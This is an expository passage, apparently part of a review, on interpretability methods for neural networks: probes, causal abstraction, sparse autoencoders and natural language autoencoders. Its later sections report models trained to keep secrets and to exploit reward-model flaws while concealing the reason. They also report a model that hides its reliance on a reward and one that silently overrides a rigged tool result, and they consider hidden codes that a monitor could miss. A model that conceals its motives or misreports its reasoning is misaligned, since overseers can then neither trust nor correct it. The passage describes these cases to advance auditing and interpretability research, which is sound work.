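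Another challenge is how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that it uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, though it may also have learned a more general procedure. One such rule might be that B1 changes sides if the last move was A1, the other player held B1, and the player who moved held C1. A separate copy of this rule for every line would resemble the trained skull network, where several parts did what one could have done. A commenter on the post replied that this may be close to the best the architecture allows. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, and Nanda and colleagues point out that it would need as many layers as moves to update the board one move at a time, as a person can.

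Local rules also suit the game, because whether a move is legal in a given position depends only on the discs in the lines that run through the square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that legality depends on the discs across the entire board, but the rest of the board matters only because earlier moves there may have changed the colour of the discs in those lines.

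The activations can still represent the position, since many small rules can produce a correct board and the edits show that later layers use it. The rules do matter if "world model" means a general understanding of how Othello works, because a network with a separate rule for each corner could get a rare pattern wrong in one corner and its mirror image right in another.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and that the board features were very similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. Their result makes it unlikely that the board is a quirk of one architecture. But similar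 features in different models don't show that the models use them, so the edits remain the better evidence on that point. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies how positions change and tries to detect violations of the rules in OthelloGPT. This is sensible, since a system could store each position correctly without having anything that amounts to the rules connecting them.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

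The two-step account of Othello-GPT describes a simple algorithm, and causal abstraction is a general way to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network's activations, changes both in the same way, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks has four items as input. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair is equal, decides whether the second pair is equal, and compares the two results. To test whether a network does this, one can proceed as follows:

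1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B), where both pairs are equal and the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a second input, such as (A, C, D, D), where the first pair is unequal.
3. Translate both activation vectors into new coordinates with an invertible function *φ*, the alignment map. In the base vector, replace the coordinates assigned to "the first pair is equal" with those from the second input.
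4. Translate the result back with *φ*⁻¹ and let the network finish.

In the algorithm, the same swap leaves the first pair unequal and the second pair equal, so the answer should now be "no". The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which it gives the same answer as the algorithm. The standard method trains *φ* to make this accuracy as high as possible.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes uninformative if *φ* can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that makes the two agree perfectly, provided that the activations at every layer still identify the input, every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and a few milder assumptions hold. Much as with an unlimited probe, the algorithm's work takes place in the map. Since the activations identify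 the input, the map can in effect look up what the algorithm would do after a swap, then supply an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test checks the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but flexible maps could still align them with the algorithm. For models with random weights, the agreement was perfect. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network. They didn't always succeed, however. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were still not powerful enough.

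### Restricting the decoder

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were close to perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Another remedy is to test the map on new material. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps no longer worked.

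Linearity alone isn't enough, as *Parasite Features* (2026) demonstrates with a neuron that has no effect on the output. A made-up activation of two numbers illustrates the problem. The first number is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. The second is −3 or +3 depending on the subject's gender, and the model doesn't use it. Two singular sentences that differ only in gender have the activations (−1, −3) and (−1, 3). Suppose a linear map converts the two numbers into their sum and their difference, and a researcher swaps only the sum. The first vector keeps its difference of 2 and receives the second vector's sum, also 2, so it becomes (2, 0). Its first number is now positive, so the verb becomes plural, and gender appears to control the verb.

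Two other papers add different restrictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention even when it's unclear where the network represents each variable, and uses a stricter definition that gives each variable its own block. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of its linear maps, which should stop them from amplifying a faint trace into a clear signal. But this limit wouldn't exclude the map in the gender example, because that map can be a rotation, which amplifies nothing.

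The Othello experiments avoid much of the problem because the researchers first trained the probes only to match known board positions, and then tested whether edits based on the probes changed the model's moves correctly. Apart from a few settings, such as the layer at which the edits began, they adjusted nothing in the probes to produce those moves. An alignment map, by contrast, is trained on the same interventions whose success is supposed to be the evidence. In the gender example, a probe trained on varied sentences to predict gender would rely on the second number alone, and editing that number would correctly leave the verb unchanged.

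A decoder is therefore a real test of what a network represents if it is no more powerful than the layers it stands in for, fails on an untrained network, and is trained on one kind of evidence and tested on another. But a decoder this restricted can miss information that the network contains. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no usable record of the board.

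## Directions in a language model labelled with concepts

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for, and nobody has a full list of such properties for ordinary text, as they do for Othello. Sparse autoencoders produce the directions first, and people or other models then label each one with a concept.

### A dictionary of directions

The method assumes that a network represents far more properties than it has units. It could do this by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly, which causes little confusion if only a few properties matter at a time. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

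A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that takes an activation vector *h* and tries to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , where *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*h* + *c*ᵢ)

Each *f*ᵢ is the strength of one direction, and is zero if that direction is inactive. Training adjusts the directions, the weights *w* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise the average, over many activations, of

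‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty for using directions, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which all have length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7*λ*, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5*λ*. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the third direction because its penalty is lower.

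Neither term in the loss measures meaning, so the loss would be the same if every direction were gibberish. Researchers add any labels later, usually based on the texts that activate a direction most.

### The Golden Gate Bridge direction

The best-known labels come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. The resulting dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and together these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Roughly two thirds of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

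One direction in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active direction, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responds to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

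To check labels like this one, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 activations per direction. The strong activations fitted well, and the weak ones less so. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post written soon afterwards, argues that the name is therefore misleading, because most of the time this direction is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak activations. They might reflect low confidence, the bridge might be a central example of a broader category, or the autoencoder might have separated the directions imperfectly. They add that the strongest activations affect behaviour most. That is a fair defence of the label as a description of the strongest activations, but a commenter on the post points out that if a later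 part of the model adds this direction to another, someone who understands only its strong activations can't say what the sum means when both are weak.

It was harder to check the opposite, whether the direction is active whenever the text is about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that they couldn't do this rigorously on a large scale, partly because it is difficult to collect texts about a concept without bias.

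### Turning a direction up

When Templeton and colleagues then held the bridge direction at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* described the experiment to the public as turning up the strength of a concept found in the model's "mind".

The experiment shows that the direction affects the output and that the effect is related to the bridge. The label also implies that the direction represents the bridge when the model reads ordinary text. A direction that meant "San Francisco landmarks", or one that merely made bridge-related words more likely, might have had much the same effect. The experiment also used a value ten times the maximum, which no ordinary text produces. The altered vision networks of Geirhos and colleagues showed that behaviour at the extremes is a poor guide to what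 a state does otherwise.

Two directions for computer code provide better evidence of misrepresentation. One is active for functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. It normally answered 2. With the addition direction set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. That answer would be correct for a function that adds, just as the edited Othello model's moves were legal on the edited board, whereas no situation would make a model's claim to be a bridge correct. The state produced with the addition direction is therefore a good candidate for a misrepresentation.

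The other direction responds to errors in code. It was active for the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active for division by zero. These tests ruled out the simpler labels "typing mistake" and "typing mistake in code". When Templeton and colleagues turned the direction up on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Both directions were hand-picked, and these interventions also went beyond the normal range. The two examples are still persuasive because the labels survived attempts to replace them with simpler ones and the effects of the edits depended on the rest of the input.

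### Labels for untrained networks

Researchers test few labels this closely, because millions of directions are too many to test by hand. They usually have one language model write a label and another use it to predict where the direction is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a good score on this test depends on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the input no longer identified the word.

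The labels for the control did about as well as guessing. The labels for the random networks often scored nearly as well as those for the trained ones, especially in larger models. Some of the examples show how a label could score well by naming a concept when the direction responded to a string of letters. In an untrained network, one direction had a label that began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Its top examples were about tennis trainers, simulators for practising tasks, and Asics trainers, which are shoes. Another had a label about people or entities with authority over something, and its top examples involved Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark.

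A random network can do this because its activations still preserve which token came in. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, and some widely spread directions also had good labels. In random networks the directions continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that the average label score can't show that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing. The bridge direction passes a harder test, since a network with random weights would not be expected to give the bridge's English, Chinese and Greek names the same direction.

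*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this kind of control a general rule. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and found apparently active voxels when they didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. According to *Go Figure* (2025), people often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable, although the study was meant to show only that such studies need this correction. If each of 10,000 voxels has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will look active by chance. A dictionary of millions of directions offers many more opportunities for a chance match.

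The proposed remedy is to apply the same interpretability method to many randomised networks and count how many of them score at least as well as the real one:

*p* = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 4 of 99 randomised networks match the real score, *p* is 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that randomising all the weights rules out such artefacts, but it rules out only those that random networks share. A label that describes a trained network correctly on one kind of text and wrongly on another would still pass the test.

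### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of them missed the rare directions. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that had no part in producing them.

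Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. In the first version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the weights that determine when each direction is active stayed at theirs. In the third, the dictionary directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third version nearly matched the ordinary one on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and did slightly better on an editing test (0.73 against 0.72).

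The editing test tries to change one fact about a word without changing others, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A training procedure chooses which directions' strengths to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, a good choice can make up for a mediocre dictionary, much as a flexible alignment map could make an untrained network appear to carry out an algorithm.

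The third version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value. By comparison, two random vectors in the 2,304-dimensional space of these activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each direction could therefore point substantially towards something meaningful. The two versions with fully random parts make a cleaner comparison, and they did worse, with editing scores of roughly 0.6. When the weights that control activity were random, only about 30 per cent of the directions had a label score above 0.7. These results still support Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion that a good score on the standard tests isn't enough, but they also suggest that training contributes something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests,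 not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Labels that fit one collection of texts

A label based on top examples also depends on where the examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that a neuron or direction in BERT could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another. For example, a direction's top sentences might all be about endings in a set of film reviews but about court verdicts in a newspaper archive. Each label would be accurate for its own collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow range of English in each collection.

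A direction can stay active in a new setting without having the same effects there. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found directions that responded strongly when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one of them halved the model's odds of choosing that name over the other (a drop of 0.7 in log odds). The average odds were about 42 to 1, so the model would usually still get the name right. When he removed fifteen such directions at once, it was right on 98 per cent of the prompts.

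The more selective directions tended to have weaker effects. When Munigety changed the names or the wording, the directions often responded as before, but their effects on the answer shrank considerably. This is one independent researcher's work on a small model and a single task. If the result holds more widely, a monitor could still detect a name correctly but no longer detect anything the model relies on.

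### Edits through a dormant path

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). This weakens the case for trusting interventions more than labels.

Take a made-up activation of two numbers. The first is +1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for all ordinary text, though if it rose to 1, later layers would make the model answer in French. A researcher suspects that the language is stored along the direction (1, 1), and tests this by copying the component along that direction from a French text to an English one:

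1. The English activation is (−1, 0) and the French one is (1, 0).
2. The component along (1, 1) depends on the sum of the two numbers, so the edit changes the English sum from −1 to 1.
3. The edit leaves the difference between the two numbers at −1, which gives (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the model answers in French. Yet in ordinary use the first number has no effect and the second never changes, so the model must choose its language by some other route. (The gender example in the discussion of alignment maps was similar, except that there the number that changed the output already had a job in ordinary sentences.)

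Makelov and colleagues propose splitting such a direction into the part that can't affect later layers and the part that can, and testing the second part alone. In the example, that means copying the second number, which replaces 0 with 0 and changes nothing. In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this definition, so the test would reject some good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, a direction that fails the test may still be correctly labelled. But the example still shows that a successful edit isn't enough to justify a label, and it suggests an easy further check of whether the part that can affect later layers ever varies when the model runs normally.

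### Some concepts or the whole computation

The claim that language models represent concepts as directions has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, some concepts have directions that the model uses. The Othello board and the addition direction are good evidence for this. In the strong form, the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that a person could understand in isolation, so a long enough list of them would describe the model completely. The strong form matters for safety because, if it is true, an auditor could search the list for anything dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found directions related to lying and deception, but they warn that a model can know about lies without telling them.

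Their list of directions was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had directions for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts tended to get their own directions if they appeared often enough in the training text, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active directions. A supporter of the strong form can conclude that the list only needs to be longer.

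Templeton and colleagues mention another explanation in passing. A model could pick out New York City by combining directions for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". It would then have no direction for New York City, but a bigger dictionary might create one anyway, because the loss is lower with one direction than with two, as in the example with (3, 4). Three colours and three shapes need only six directions, yet a dictionary with enough room could use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. One "San Francisco" direction in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The model may really use some of these finer directions. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a large enough one could have a separate direction for every activation in its training data, which would explain nothing.

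A more general objection is that labelled directions cannot explain everything a model understands. Suppose a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" direction. Earlier layers had to work out that the text was Arabic, and later layers have to respond suitably. If understanding at each of these steps required another labelled direction, the series would never end. Daniel Dennett argued in *Styles of Mental Representation* that some knowledge has to be tacit, meaning that a system is disposed to behave in the right way without any part of it explicitly representing that knowledge. A chess program that searches through thousands of positions may choose one move over another without any internal state that records why. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing that goal. A language model might likewise pursue a goal consistently without a direction for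 it, and an auditor with a complete list of directions would miss that goal.

The defence is that directions are only the values in the computation, and the weights are the operations that turn one value into the next. This answers the regress, and there is some evidence that the intermediate values are where one would expect them. When a model was given a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", the two directions with the most influence on the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some values, like a counter inside a program, might have no meaning in terms of the text, though Templeton and colleagues found directions even for positions in a list, whatever the items were. But this defence keeps only part of the strong form, because if the operations matter too, a list of labelled values isn't a complete description. The list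 also still leaves out the bacterium's goal.

### Days around a circle

Some values also don't fit on a single direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Intervening on the circles showed that the models use them to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

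If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further round the circle, Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Rotating the activation by two sevenths of a turn moves any day forward two days, but adding a fixed vector does not. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.40), which is well outside the circle and far from Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97).

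A sparse autoencoder might produce one direction for each day, and all seven labels could be correct, but the list would leave out the order of the days, which the model uses in its calculation. The circle is image-like in the sense defined earlier. It also seems to meet Mallory's condition for a structural representation, since the calculation depends on how the points are arranged.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its activations for different counts lie along a curve. Dictionary directions each cover a stretch of this curve, much as place cells each cover a stretch of a track. Attention heads then twist the whole curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

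One can keep the strong form by allowing a feature to be a plane or a curve as well as a direction. This may well be the right way to describe these models, but it gives up the claim that each direction has a meaning of its own. Neither axis of the circle of days stands for anything a person would name, and interpreting the point for one day requires knowing where the other six are.

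## Activations translated into sentences

A label for a direction is usually a word or a short phrase, and hundreds of directions may be active at once. Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary English. Sentences can express how things are related, which a list of labels can't. They also contain several claims at once, for example about the text the model has processed, the text it will produce next and why, and evidence for one claim may not support the others.

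### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activation. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. At the placeholder, an early layer adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

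*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle can't have copied it. But they found that the oracle often guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

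An oracle's answers may also reflect its own knowledge rather than the other model's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods for turning activations into text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 answered 64 per cent correctly from the input text alone. With activations and no text, the two methods scored 64 and 38 per cent. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

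In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught the describing model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave it activations from a model that had never learned these facts. A method that translated the activations faithfully should have failed, but the two methods got between 12 and 50 per cent of the answers right, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even a guess comes from the describing model rather than the activation.

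When only the model under study had learned facts of this kind, neither method recovered any of them. Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results with their own version of the test, in which the prompt contained only an invented person's name. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. So an oracle can sometimes recover facts that only the other model has learned, but a user can't tell from the answer when this has happened.

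### From activation to text and back

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, and nobody has these for most of what an activation may contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by translating an activation into English and then back into an activation. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

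- The **verbaliser** is a complete copy. A fixed prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes an explanation of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
- The **reconstructor** is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation, and a final learned step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

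Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the estimate. This is the same reconstruction error used for a sparse autoencoder, except that the estimate is computed from English text instead of a list of active directions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

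Here *h̄* is the average of all the activations. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The NLA first scales every activation to length 1, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that only the angle *θ* between an activation and its reconstruction then affects the score, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos *θ*. An explanation therefore can't depend on the activation's size, which is one of the things people mean by its energy. If the size carried information, perhaps about how certain the model was, the scaling would remove it.

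The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because it samples words, and one cannot change a sampled word by a small amount and calculate the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it with reinforcement learning. In their NLAs for open models, the verbaliser generates several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations that give more accurate reconstructions more likely.

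### What the verbaliser learns before reinforcement learning

An unmodified copy of the model can't do this job because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. The developers gave both parts a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write about the text up to that point. The verbaliser learned to produce this writing from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the writing. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

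The prompt for Opus 4.5, given in the appendix, asked it to name the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text broke off. For a passage of Korean history that ended at "Annals of the Jos", Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed. This was a sensible inference from the passage, made without seeing any activations. The verbaliser therefore learned to write about a model's thinking from another model's guesses. The developers concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

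The reconstruction error doesn't require an explanation to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the developers penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from its style after the warm start. In simplified form, it receives the reward

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* · log(*p*/*p*₀)

where *p* is the probability of the explanation now, *p*₀ is its probability under the warm-started verbaliser, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm adds up over the tokens. A token that went from a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.4, whereas a piece of gibberish that went from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 4.6. Averaged over explanations, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without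 Explaining*, stress that the warm start and this penalty are what keep the explanations fluent. A reader shouldn't take the fluency as a sign that they are accurate.

The two parts might still have developed a private code inside ordinary-looking prose. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

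### "Rabbit" and "mouse"

To find out whether an explanation concerns anything the model uses, the developers edited explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into interventions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Explanations of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit several times. The experiment went as follows:

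1. Take an explanation from the line break and change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout.
2. Run the reconstructor on the original and on the edited text, and subtract the first result from the second. Call the difference Δ.
3. Add Δ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction *α* of the activation's length: *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.
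4. Let the model write the second line.

When *α* was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the developers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

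Because of the subtraction, this tests only the edited words, not the rest of the explanation. The same explanations contained invented details, including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such details contribute about equally to the reconstruction in both versions, so their effect largely cancels out. The result supports the claim that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, and it shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a change in the right direction. However, a vector that only made the word "mouse" more likely might also have produced many of these endings.

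A second experiment addresses that last possibility. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The developers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of the formula and added the resulting difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it can't have worked by promoting a word.

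This is better evidence that the explanation picked out something about the reward, but the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model answers with an even number, and the developers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. They take the result as evidence about one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state could then represent the instructions, or be a disposition to give certain outputs, and still respond to the edit as a belief would.

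### From an explanation to its cause

Some explanations led the developers to causes they could check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka and the answer was in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the explanations mentioned Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the developers replaced the vodka with champagne. Across five conversations, each with an answer in a different language, the explanations named that language well before the answer began and hardly ever named another foreign language.

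This made the developers suspect that the model had learned from faulty examples, in which someone had translated a foreign user's message into English but left the answer untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirms where the behaviour came from. The discovery is weaker evidence for the explanations' more detailed claim that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, because a state that meant only "answer in Russian" would have led to the same discovery.

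In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the developers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the verbaliser's explanations, it had worked out 491 in advance and fell back on that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly individual directions contribute to an output, supported this claim about the model's processing without relying on the verbaliser.

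The developers also set up an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from made-up documents about a nonexistent research paper. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, so the model put chocolate into its recipes and concealed the reason. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, an automated auditor with an NLA discovered the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

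The concern about a verbaliser's own knowledge applies here because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation. The documents about the invented paper had therefore shaped its weights too, and it could have mentioned the flaws whatever the activation contained. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not reward models, which fits earlier findings about where the model represents the general idea and suggests that the activation contributed something.

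### False details in useful explanations

Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the explanations' claims about the text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging single claims. False claims remained about as common throughout training.

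The results are worse for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs released by Anthropic and three they trained themselves. They counted a claim as supported only if the source text stated or implied it. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the released NLAs' explanations were unsupported, as were 78 to 84 per cent of those from their own NLAs. In their training runs, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. Their models and scoring method differed from Anthropic's, so their finding about training and Anthropic's may both be correct.

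The explanations became more useful at the same time. Lek and colleagues had another model answer questions, such as who lent whom a book, from an explanation alone. They compared the right explanation with one for a similar text that had the opposite answer. After the warm start, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the other explanation did. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the factor was between three and eleven.

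One of their examples suggests how explanations can become more useful and less truthful at the same time. The source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All of these are wrong, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" share several letters with "Grizzell", which may help a reconstructor.

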